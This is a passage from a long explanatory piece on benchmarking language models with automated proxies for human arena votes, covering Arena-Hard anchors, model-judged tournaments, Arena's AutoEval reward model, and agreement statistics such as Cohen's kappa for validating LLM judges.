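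Selecting prompts this way brought the ranking of models much closer to the arena's. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The ranking from the selected prompts had a 91.5% correlation with the arena's, against 45.5% for the random prompts. Easy prompts are poor tests because weak models can also answer them well. In a separate check, GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B grew with the number of qualities a prompt had.

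However, the selected prompts no longer represent what visitors ask. Most are well-defined technical problems, so a model that voters like for its conversation or its French gains little from those strengths.

LMSYS chose the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the anchor and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge compared each of a model's 500 answers with the anchor's twice, once in each order, for a total of 1,000 verdicts. LMSYS put the cost of a run at $25 in April 2024, and Li and colleagues later put it at $20, or 2 cents per verdict.

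### Agreement and separability

Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to agree with human preference and to separate models with confidence. They measured separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 pairs formed by the 20 models in their test, while MT-Bench separated only 43.

To measure agreement, LMSYS took the pairs of models that the arena's votes could separate. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates the two models and ranks them in the same order as the arena, −1 if it separates them and ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 if its confidence intervals for them overlap. The agreement score is the average over all these pairs. If a benchmark gets 93 of 100 pairs right and 2 wrong, and leaves 5 undecided, its agreement is 91%.

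The later paper defines agreement slightly differently, giving a 0 to pairs that the votes cannot separate. Under that definition, no benchmark could score above 85.8%, the share of pairs that the votes separated. The paper reports 90.9% for Arena-Hard, so its figures cannot come from that definition.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
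| Agreement with the arena | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The three benchmarks score almost equally well on Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores how certain each position is. MT-Bench put the models in roughly the right order, but its 80 questions were too few to show that most pairs of models differed. Separability matters because a developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know whether the difference is real.

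A judge can have high separability and still be inaccurate. One that always chose the longer answer, for example, would confidently separate many models. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement fell from 89.1% to 66.7%. Arena-Hard separated slightly more pairs than the votes did, but this does not show that it was more accurate, and its intervals, like Arena's, do not account for bias.

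LMSYS also treated each benchmark as a forecast of which of two models the arena would rank higher. It graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. The score penalizes confident mistakes most, and lower is better. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. A random sample of 20,000 votes on the same 20 models scored 0.08. Each vote counts for two models, so by this measure a $25 run of Arena-Hard predicted the ranking about as well as 2,000 votes per model.

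That result is impressive, but it comes from the benchmark's own designers and from models that varied widely in strength, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo. Li and colleagues got the better-known figure of 98.6% agreement, given in the paper's abstract, after removing the estimated effects of style from both the votes and the verdicts.

The first version quickly became outdated because its anchor, the March 2023 GPT-4, did. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists 72 models that the judge compared with this anchor. The best, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

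A second version followed in spring 2025. It has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page dates the data set's last update to 1 May 2025. Researchers still use this version to study judging methods, but both judges are now several generations old.

### When nearly every model loses to the anchor

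An anchor saves verdicts only if the comparisons with it reveal differences between the other models. Suppose models A and B answer 100 prompts, and A's answer is better than B's on 60 of them. An operator who does not compare them directly could use a very strong anchor or a middling one. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the results would look roughly like this:

| Comparison | A's wins | B's wins | Prompts that tell A and B apart | Split of those prompts |
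|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each against a very strong anchor | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 to 4 |
| Each against a middling anchor | 55 | 45 | 50 | 30 to 20 |
| A directly against B | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 to 40 |

Against the strong anchor, both models lose on 90 prompts, so those prompts don't help show which of the two is better. The other ten favour A by 6 to 4. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to A 38% of the time. That probability is 10% for the middling anchor's 30 to 20 split and 3% for the direct comparison. To match the certainty of the direct comparison, the operator would need about 200 prompts with the middling anchor and 1,000 with the strong one. A very weak anchor causes the same problem, because both models beat it on nearly every prompt.

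Real benchmarks have come close to this. In April 2024, 32 of the 35 other models on LMSYS's Arena-Hard leaderboard scored below the anchor. The lowest-scoring, Gemma 2B, had a win rate of 3%.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of anchor affects rankings on Arena-Hard's second version. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts, which produced 866,250 verdicts. They then treated each model in turn as the anchor, ranked the models using only comparisons with that anchor, and compared the result with the judge's full ranking and with the ranking from Arena's votes.

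The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the middling Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor for reproducing the judge's full ranking, with a tau of 0.96. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst anchor, with a tau of 0.82. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, reached 0.83. On AlpacaEval's prompts, where the researchers tested 11 models, tau fell to 0.60 with the weak Falcon 40B as anchor.

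The match with Arena's voted order was much looser. Tau ranged from 0.32 with o3 as anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B, and 18 of the 22 anchors fell between 0.43 and 0.54. The average was 0.48, so on average 74% of model pairs were in the same order as in the voted ranking.

Comparing all pairs raised this only to 0.50, so most of the disagreement with voters came from the judge. The anchors that best reproduced the judge's ranking also did not always match the voters best. Qwen3 235B was third from last at reproducing the judge's ranking but second at matching the voters. The study therefore gives good reason to choose a middling anchor to reduce the number of verdicts needed, but weaker reason to expect it to match the voters better. The case against using o3 as an anchor is stronger, since it came last on both measures with every judge.

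For a given judge, changing the anchor moved tau against the human-vote ranking by 0.16 to 0.30, while changing the judge moved it by 0.18 when all pairs were compared. Developers usually choose the judge far more carefully than the anchor.

o3 did so badly as an anchor because it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and on those prompts the other models could differ only in how heavily they lost. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ, and they count a narrow defeat and a heavy one as different verdicts. For this reason, the average share of informative prompts with o3 as the anchor was 45%, rather than one third or less. With o3-mini, the best anchor on this measure, it was 61%.

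Suppose one model is better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. Detecting this difference with 80% power in a one-sided test takes 617 informative prompts. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with o3-mini as the anchor and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. A test that also uses the size of each win would still need 930 prompts with an average anchor.

A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Arena points, about the gap between first and fifteenth place in Arena's text ranking in November 2026. A benchmark of this size could not reliably rank the leading models, even with a judge that voted exactly as people do, unless the hard prompts widen the gaps between those models considerably.

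Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an anchor when there are only two or three models, since comparing all pairs then takes no more verdicts. For more models, they recommend using a mid-performing model as the anchor and running a short trial first. A trial with ten prompts and at least three models was enough to estimate fairly well how informative each anchor would be. The right anchor changes as models improve. Replacing it keeps the comparisons informative, but the new win rates can't be compared with the old ones.

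### Letting the models judge one another

Some researchers had the ranked models do the judging instead of using a fixed anchor and a single judge. Auto-Arena, by Zhao and colleagues, also drops the fixed prompts. One language model writes questions in MT-Bench's eight categories, and two others debate the questions over three rounds, answering, criticizing each other and asking follow-up questions.

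A committee of the five highest-ranked models, excluding the debaters and models from their families, then judges the debate. Each judge gives a verdict, reads the others' verdicts and may change its own before the majority decides.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by using Swiss pairing, a chess tournament method in which each player meets only a few opponents of similar rank. With nine models, each meets four others instead of eight. At forty debates per pairing, the experiment required about 720 debates and cost about $45, or $5 per model.

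The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation with Arena's of 91.67% on nine models and 92.14% with six more added. On the nine models, the correlation was 86.67% without the debates and 88.33% without the committee's discussion.

Nine models are too few for such differences to mean much. Swapping two adjacent models in an otherwise perfect order of nine lowers the correlation by 1.67 points, so three such swaps would account for the debates' apparent benefit and two for the discussion's. The comparison with other benchmarks is just as unreliable. Zhao and colleagues measured a correlation of 85.71% for Arena-Hard in the first experiment and 45.36% in the second, while Li and colleagues had found 93.2% on their 20 models. Debates may also reward skills that arena voters never see, such as finding an opponent's weak points.

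*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has every model judge all the others to dilute the bias of any single judge, but the number of verdicts grows with the cube of the number of models. Ten models form 45 pairs with eight judges for each, or 360 verdicts per question, and 66 models would need 137,280.

They therefore insert the models one at a time. The list starts with six models ranked by a full comparison. The other models first judge a new model against the one in the middle of the list, and the result places it in the upper or lower half. The search continues within that half until the new model has a rough place. The judges then compare it with its nearest neighbours, and repeat this if its place changes. Judgments from models with higher scores carry more weight.

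On MT-Bench's questions, this took 521,495 verdicts, compared with 2,245,874 for all pairs, and the correlation with Arena's ranking was almost the same (0.957 and 0.956). Stopping at the rough place took 320,715 verdicts and gave a correlation of 0.952. Yin and colleagues do not report the cost in dollars. At Arena-Hard's 2 cents per verdict, the 521,495 verdicts would cost about $10,000, though many of the judges could be much cheaper models.

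Across several subjects, the method's Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.957 on 15 models, 0.967 on 30 and 0.974 on 66. The last figure is based on far more models than Auto-Arena's, but many pairs in a list of 66 are easy to order. MixEval, a benchmark that grades answers against a key instead of having a judge compare them, reached 0.965 on the same 66 models.

Yin and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that favours consensus among the models. They ranked a small group of models on each question and kept the questions whose rankings were closest to the average. This makes the results more consistent, but if the judges share a preference that voters lack, this selection will tend to keep the questions where that preference shows.

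## Reward models trained on past votes

A reward model learns from recorded votes what people tend to prefer, whereas an LLM judge follows written instructions about what makes a good answer. On 30 July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which uses a reward model to score new models while human votes accumulate. Nearly everything known about AutoEval comes from Arena, which sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

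### One number per answer

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how reward models are usually built. The developer adds a small output layer to an ordinary language model, which produces a single number instead of the next word. The model processes the prompt and the answer, and the new layer converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a reward score. Researchers first applied reward models trained on human preferences to control problems, and later used them to train language models to summarize text and follow instructions.

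Arena's reward model is pointwise, meaning it scores each answer without the other as input. Its scores therefore cannot depend on which answer is on the left, as an LLM judge's might. It also cannot compare the answers, for example to detect that they give different dates for the same event.

Pointwise scores also impose a strict order. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, but real voters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists consistent ordering among the assumptions behind such models that often fail in practice. Others are that a single scale captures quality and that it doesn't matter who is voting. If half the voters want a short answer and half want a detailed one, the model can at best predict an even split.

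### How a vote changes the model

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that the voter chose and the answer that the voter rejected. The reward model gives the two answers scores, *r*(chosen) and *r*(rejected), and the difference between them gives the predicted probability of that vote:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))).

The training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is −ln(p). It is close to zero if the model gave the actual vote a high probability, and large if the model gave it a probability near zero. According to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), this has become the default loss for training reward models on pairs.

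If the model scores the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the predicted probability of the vote, p, is 38% and the loss is 0.97. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the first score and lower the second. The size of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.62 here. If the chosen answer had already been 3 units ahead, p would have been 95% and 1 − p only 0.05.

The correction changes weights that the reward model uses for every answer, so a vote on one cover letter also affects the scores of other cover letters. This lets the model score answers that nobody has voted on. An Elo update, by contrast, changes only the scores of the two players.

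The probability formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. If an answer's strength is *s* = e^*r*, then *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)) gives the probability above. The leaderboard fit assigns one strength to each language model, while the reward model assigns one to each answer. A one-unit difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Arena points.

Disagreement among voters is useful in training. If 60% of voters prefer one kind of answer to another, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%, which requires a score difference of 0.41 between the two. A well-trained model therefore predicts both which answer most voters will choose and how divided they will be.

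A reward model's score for an answer has no meaning on its own. The model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to that prompt would not change its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training, to see how often it picks the preferred answer and whether its probabilities are accurate.

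### AutoEval's four steps

AutoEval samples real prompts from the live arena and other models' existing answers to them. The new model answers the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt and turns the difference into a fractional vote. Arena then combines these fractional votes with the human votes for all the other models and computes the Arena score in the usual way.

Only the new model has to generate answers. At the answer lengths and list prices used earlier for Claude Fable 5, 5,000 answers would cost about $70, not counting hidden reasoning. The new model is also compared with many current models instead of a single anchor, which avoids the problem of an anchor that beats nearly every other model.

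Arena can also choose prompts from one domain, which helps in categories where human votes arrive slowly. But the other models' scores in that category still depend on human votes. Thousands of automated votes on French prompts could measure a new model's win rate precisely, yet its score would still be uncertain if its opponents had few human votes on French prompts.

### From two reward scores to an Arena score

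Suppose the existing answer to a prompt has a reward score of 1.2 and the new model's answer has 1.6. Arena applies a softmax, which divides e^1.6 by the sum of e^1.6 and e^1.2. The result is 4.95/8.27, or 0.60, so the new model gets 0.60 of a vote and its opponent gets 0.40.

Here are that prompt and three others, each with an opponent whose Arena score is 1500:

| Prompt | Existing answer | New model's answer | Difference | Vote for the new model |
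|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The new model's votes average 0.545. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, the fit gives the new model a score of about 1531, at which it would win 54.5% of battles against them. With whole votes, each side would have won twice and the new model would have scored 1500. Fractional votes record that the win on prompt 3 was clear and the loss on prompt 2 was narrow.

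A fractional vote above one half can still lower a model's score. If the new model's score were 1647, its expected vote under the fit would be 0.70 against an opponent at 1500, so a vote of 0.60 would lower its score. If its score were 1500 after 1,000 votes against equal opponents, the same vote would raise it by about 0.07 points, compared with 0.35 for an outright win.

In an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, the automated votes would also change the opponents' scores. If the reward model underrated one company's answers, the new model would beat that company's models too often, and their scores would fall. Arena could prevent this by holding those scores fixed, but it has not said whether it does.

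### Accuracy compared with LLM judges

Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than the LLM judges it tried, which were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. It explains that prompts on the site are often hard and the competing models strong, so neither answer is better in every respect. It found that LLM judges have trouble choosing in such cases, while the reward model still captures what people prefer.

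The size of the advantage is unclear because Arena has not published the accuracy of the judges or the reward model. If a judge matched 65% of votes, an improvement of 8 to 10 percentage points would bring the reward model to 73–75%, but a relative improvement of 8% to 10% would bring it to only 70–72%. Arena also doesn't give the judges' instructions or explain how it counted ties. The judges were no longer the newest models when AutoEval launched, since Arena had added GPT-5.6 Sol to its agent ranking on 13 July.

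Even so, the direction of the result is plausible. Lambert writes that prompted language models tend to score lower than reward models on tests designed for reward models. *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, which compares the two methods on website-building battles, found that a reward model can be more accurate and cheaper to run when it has enough training data from the same kind of task. Arena has an unusually large amount of such data, including millions of votes from the site whose future votes it wants to predict.

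Arena has also trained a reward model for image generation, using more than 3 million preference pairs. On MMRB2, a public benchmark from Meta, it scored more than 9 points above the next-best pointwise reward model for images. That comparison doesn't include LLM judges, so it isn't evidence of how large the advantage over them is for text.

### Votes that are hard to learn from

The standard loss requires a winner for each vote, but some votes are ties, which can mean that both answers were good or that both were bad. Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer, as the leaderboard does, pushes the two scores together but doesn't teach the model whether both scores should be high or low.

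Draws may also be better evidence about the prompt than about the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of arena battles in which 30–40% of votes were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were about equally likely whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later battles, including draws, by a relative 1–3%.

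A reward model can instead predict ties as a separate outcome. In a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, an answer has to be ahead by a threshold to win. With a threshold of 0.5, two answers with equal scores would each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time. The frequency of ties depends on the prompt, so a single threshold for all prompts would probably be too simple. Arena writes that ties need explicit modelling but does not describe its method. The fractional vote in AutoEval has no separate share for a tie.

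Votes late in a conversation are also difficult because they may depend partly on text that neither competing model wrote. After a vote, the site can continue the conversation with two new models, and both receive the winning answer as context, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. After a tie, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side. One session in the data reached 118 votes. LMArena found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to do better when the earlier answers came from their own family.

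Coding answers are hard to judge from their text alone. A voter who asks for a website may care whether the buttons work, how the page looks and how easy it is to use, as well as whether the code is sound. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore supplies an interaction trace, a record of what happened when the site was used, alongside the source code. The LLM judge receives both for each of two websites and compares them twice, with the sides swapped. The reward model trains on the same kind of information using the Bradley–Terry loss.

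As language models improve, obvious failures become rarer and the differences between answers subtler. If 55% of voters would choose one of two answers, even a perfect reward model would match a randomly chosen voter only 55% of the time. Its fractional votes could still be accurate on average, but small errors in them would matter more because the language models' scores are close. Voters' standards also shift, so the reward model must be trained on recent votes as well as old ones.

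### How human votes replace a provisional score

Arena labels the automated scores "AutoEval" and updates them once it has enough human votes to validate them. The "preliminary" label applies only to scores based on human votes.

Arena has not said how many human votes are enough. Its evaluation policy doesn't mention AutoEval. In that policy, Arena promises to record every change to the leaderboard's methods in the changelog, but it added no entry about AutoEval between AutoEval's launch and 26 October.

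It is also unclear whether the human votes eventually replace the automated ones or are added to them. Suppose 10,000 automated votes put a model at 1520, and the first 1,000 human votes put it at 1500. If every vote had equal weight, the combined score would be about 1518, so the human votes would hardly correct the automated score.

Outsiders can't settle these questions with LMArena's published ranking code, because the company has not released the reward model, its training code or the full set of votes used to train it. It also has not said how many automated votes go into a score or how it calculates the score's confidence interval. Its main evidence that the scores are reliable is its own comparison with later human votes, which showed close agreement.

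### Thousands of votes from one model

Automated votes are easy to collect in large enough numbers to make the sampling error very small. In the four-prompt example, the fractional votes have a standard deviation of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 for wins and losses between equal models. This smaller spread reduces the 95% margin from 681/√*n* to about 272/√*n* points.

But all these votes come from the same reward model. Suppose it likes the new model's way of opening an answer more than voters do, and so scores each of its answers 0.1 too high. Between closely matched answers, this adds 0.025 to each fractional vote, or about 17 Arena points to the final score. More votes would not reduce the error:

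| Automated votes | 95% margin from sampling | Error from the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±8.6 | 17 |
| 10,000 | ±2.7 | 17 |
| 100,000 | ±0.9 | 17 |

In each row, the interval would probably miss the score voters would have given, and the extra votes only make the wrong score look more certain. Human voters have biases too, but individual quirks partly cancel out across thousands of people. The biases voters share are part of the score a proxy is supposed to predict, and the reward model adds its own errors to them.

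This problem is especially likely to affect new models because their answers may have traits that were rare in the training votes. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and it may make the same mistake on thousands of prompts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts as a judge with human votes on the same arena battles and found that the uncorrected verdicts gave biased win rates. Tests with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Uncorrected verdicts could also rank models in the wrong order.

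## Checking single verdicts against single votes

The simplest way to test a proxy is to give it battles that people have already judged and count how often its verdict matches the vote. This works for both LLM judges and reward models, but many researchers skip it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed papers on uncertainty in generated text and found 61 that used an automated judge to decide whether answers were correct, of which only 14 checked the judge against people.

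### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of battles in which the verdict and the vote match. It can be high simply because one outcome is common. Suppose a strong model meets a weak one in 100 battles, and there are no ties:

| | Voter chose the strong model | Voter chose the weak model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the strong model | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge chose the weak model | 10 | 10 | 20 |
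| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge matches the voters in 80 battles, which is as many as it would match if it always picked the strong model without reading either answer.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if they picked each model just as often but ignored the answers. Here both would pick the strong model 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and the weak one 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, or 68% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

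Real tests can be even more lopsided. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is supposed to be acceptable. Native speakers did not support the intended label in 5.5% of the pairs. A panel of three LLM validators agreed with people on 94.9% of pairs, but a validator that approved every pair would have scored about 94.5%. The panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs.

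Kappa also depends on how the researcher records the outcomes. In the example above, suppose the strong model appears on a random side and the researcher records "left" or "right" instead of the model's name. Each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.60, although no verdict has changed. When outcomes are recorded by side, a judge can raise kappa by favoring the model that is generally better, whereas kappa recorded by model measures whether the judge can tell when the weaker model has given the better answer.

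Because the two measures can differ so much, a pass mark for judges is ambiguous unless researchers specify which measure it applies to. For *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of emergency situation reports, the researchers planned to require agreement of at least 0.7 but did not specify the measure. All four LLM judges passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa.

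### Where "over 80% agreement" comes from

The claim that LLM judges agree with people over 80% of the time comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. Six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, answered the benchmark's 80 questions. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each compared answers to at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. For a second test, the researchers sampled 3,000 votes from the arena's early traffic.

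They calculated agreement with and without ties. The MT-Bench rows below are for the first question of each conversation:

| Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an MT-Bench voter | 66% | 85% |
| Two MT-Bench voters | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and an arena voter | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and an arena voter | 53% | 84% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

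The 85% figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the voter picked a winner. In the other 484, at least one of them had called a tie, or GPT-4 had changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, which they also counted as a tie. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the voter matched in only about a third of those 484.

Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. With ties included, GPT-4's rate of agreement with arena voters was 10 or 11 points higher than those of GPT-3.5 and Claude, but without them its lead was 3 or 4 points. Leaving out ties also removes any battle in which the judge's verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped. About 63% of the arena battles remained for GPT-4, compared with 48% for Claude. Arena's ranking counts ties, so a proxy for that ranking should be tested on them too.

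Agreement also depends on how evenly matched the models are. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on pairs of models with similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs. The 2023 test had many unequal pairs. Today's leading models are only a few Arena points apart, so an average from that test probably overstates how often an equally good judge would agree with people about them.

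### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the same kind of check on 21 judges from nine companies, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79% to 85% and kappa was 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement, with both on a 0 to 100 scale.

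Claude Opus 4.6 had 85% agreement with human voters but a kappa of only 0.49, and chance explains only part of that gap. For two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, so correcting for chance lowers the result by about 15 points. The other 21 points seem to come from ties, because the raw figure leaves out battles that the human voters called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement was about one third, as the researchers estimate, a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to 66% agreement with ties included, the same as GPT-4's figure in 2023.

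Balanced labels lower chance agreement, though Norman and colleagues believe they raise it and use MT-Bench's balanced labels to explain the size of the gap. Two raters who each use three outcomes equally often match by chance 33% of the time, but if both favor the same outcome and choose it 80% of the time, they match by chance at least 66% of the time.

Norman and colleagues' work on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, shows how badly a lopsided set of labels can distort kappa. The standard loading program always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A". A judge that picks A in 95% of pairs then has 95% raw agreement, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. After they randomized the answer order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

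A judge that ranks high on one benchmark may rank low on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench order could easily change, since neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly, but it doesn't measure how well they predict votes. Recent arena battles would be a better test of a judge meant to replace arena votes.

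### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Voters disagree, so even a perfect judge fails to match some votes. But a judge that sides with the majority can match people more often than they match one another. If 80% of voters would prefer answer A in a battle, a judge that picks A matches 80% of them, while two random voters match each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling for MT-Bench, where two voters matched 81% of the time without ties. If voters were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the best possible judge would also match 81% of votes. If voters split in the same proportion on every comparison, it would match 89%. GPT-4's 85% was within this range in 2023, and the best of the 21 judges in 2026 also reached 85%. The judges may have had little room to improve on this test, however much better they had become at other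 things.

In 2024 LMSYS measured how much arena voters and experts disagree. It sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students, whom LMSYS treated as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and used a search engine to check facts.

| Who is compared | Battles with Llama 2 13B | Battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
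|---|---|---|
| Voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voter and GPT-4 as judge | 75.6% | 75.6% |

LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. It estimated that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. It attributed most of this gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, but did not report how many such errors there were. The gap was about 14 points for the Llama battles and 1 point for the GPT-3.5 battles. With 160 battles, each percentage has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points.

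Chance agreement was high in this test because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama 2 13B, voters preferred it 81% of the time and expert 1 preferred it 89% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people with those rates would match 75% of the time by chance, slightly more than the 73% that LMSYS observed. The voters and this expert clearly agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was better overall, but there is little sign that they agreed on which battles Llama 2 13B won.

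GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76% to 81% of the time, a little more than with the voters. When a judge detects a false statement that the voter missed, its verdict counts as wrong if it is scored against the vote. This scoring is appropriate for predicting Arena's ranking, but not for finding the more accurate answer.

Some disagreement arises because people interpret the question differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied rating tasks in which more than one answer is reasonable. Researchers usually make each person choose one rating and then combine the choices into a single correct label. In one of the paper's examples, this method ranked the best judge second from last.

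Judges and people disagree most when the answers are close. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, compared an automated judge's scores with 2,990 human choices. The judge and the person agreed 47% of the time when the judge's two scores were less than 2 points apart, and 87% when they were at least 10 points apart.

### How many human labels a check needs

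A small sample can easily approve a poor judge. Suppose a developer wants a judge that matches at least 75% of votes, and a candidate's true rate is 70%. The candidate may still pass by luck:

| Battles with a human label | 95% margin of error | Chance that the candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points | 28% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 16% |
| 300 | ±5 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | under 0.1% |

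*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared. The labelled items should be a random sample, with none used to tune the judge. Thirty labels can show that a judge is nearly useless, but they can't reliably distinguish one that matches 70% of votes from one that matches 75%. Arena has millions of past votes, so it rarely has too few labels, except in new subjects, in less common languages, or for models too recent to have many votes.

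Fewer votes may be enough to learn which of two systems people prefer. For 23 pairs with a clear human preference, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that 25 to 100 votes gave a stable winner.

Human labels are most useful for choosing between two judges when the judges disagree, since a label on any other item raises or lowers both scores together. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, had DeepSeek and Claude judge the same 3,000 responses, and they disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. A random sample of 504 responses would have contained only about 42 disagreements.

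The researcher sided with DeepSeek in about three of every five disagreements. With 252 cases, that is strong evidence that DeepSeek was closer to this person's judgment, but with 42 it could easily have been chance. To estimate agreement across all the responses, the researchers weighted the judges' agreements and disagreements by how often each occurred. DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. Without the weighting, disagreements would have counted for half of the estimate instead of 8%, and both rates would have been much lower.

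Other methods also choose which items people should label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) selects a subset whose reliability statistics resemble those of the full set. It estimated judges' reliability more accurately than random selection did, and at a lower labelling cost. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing search results into groups and sampling from each.

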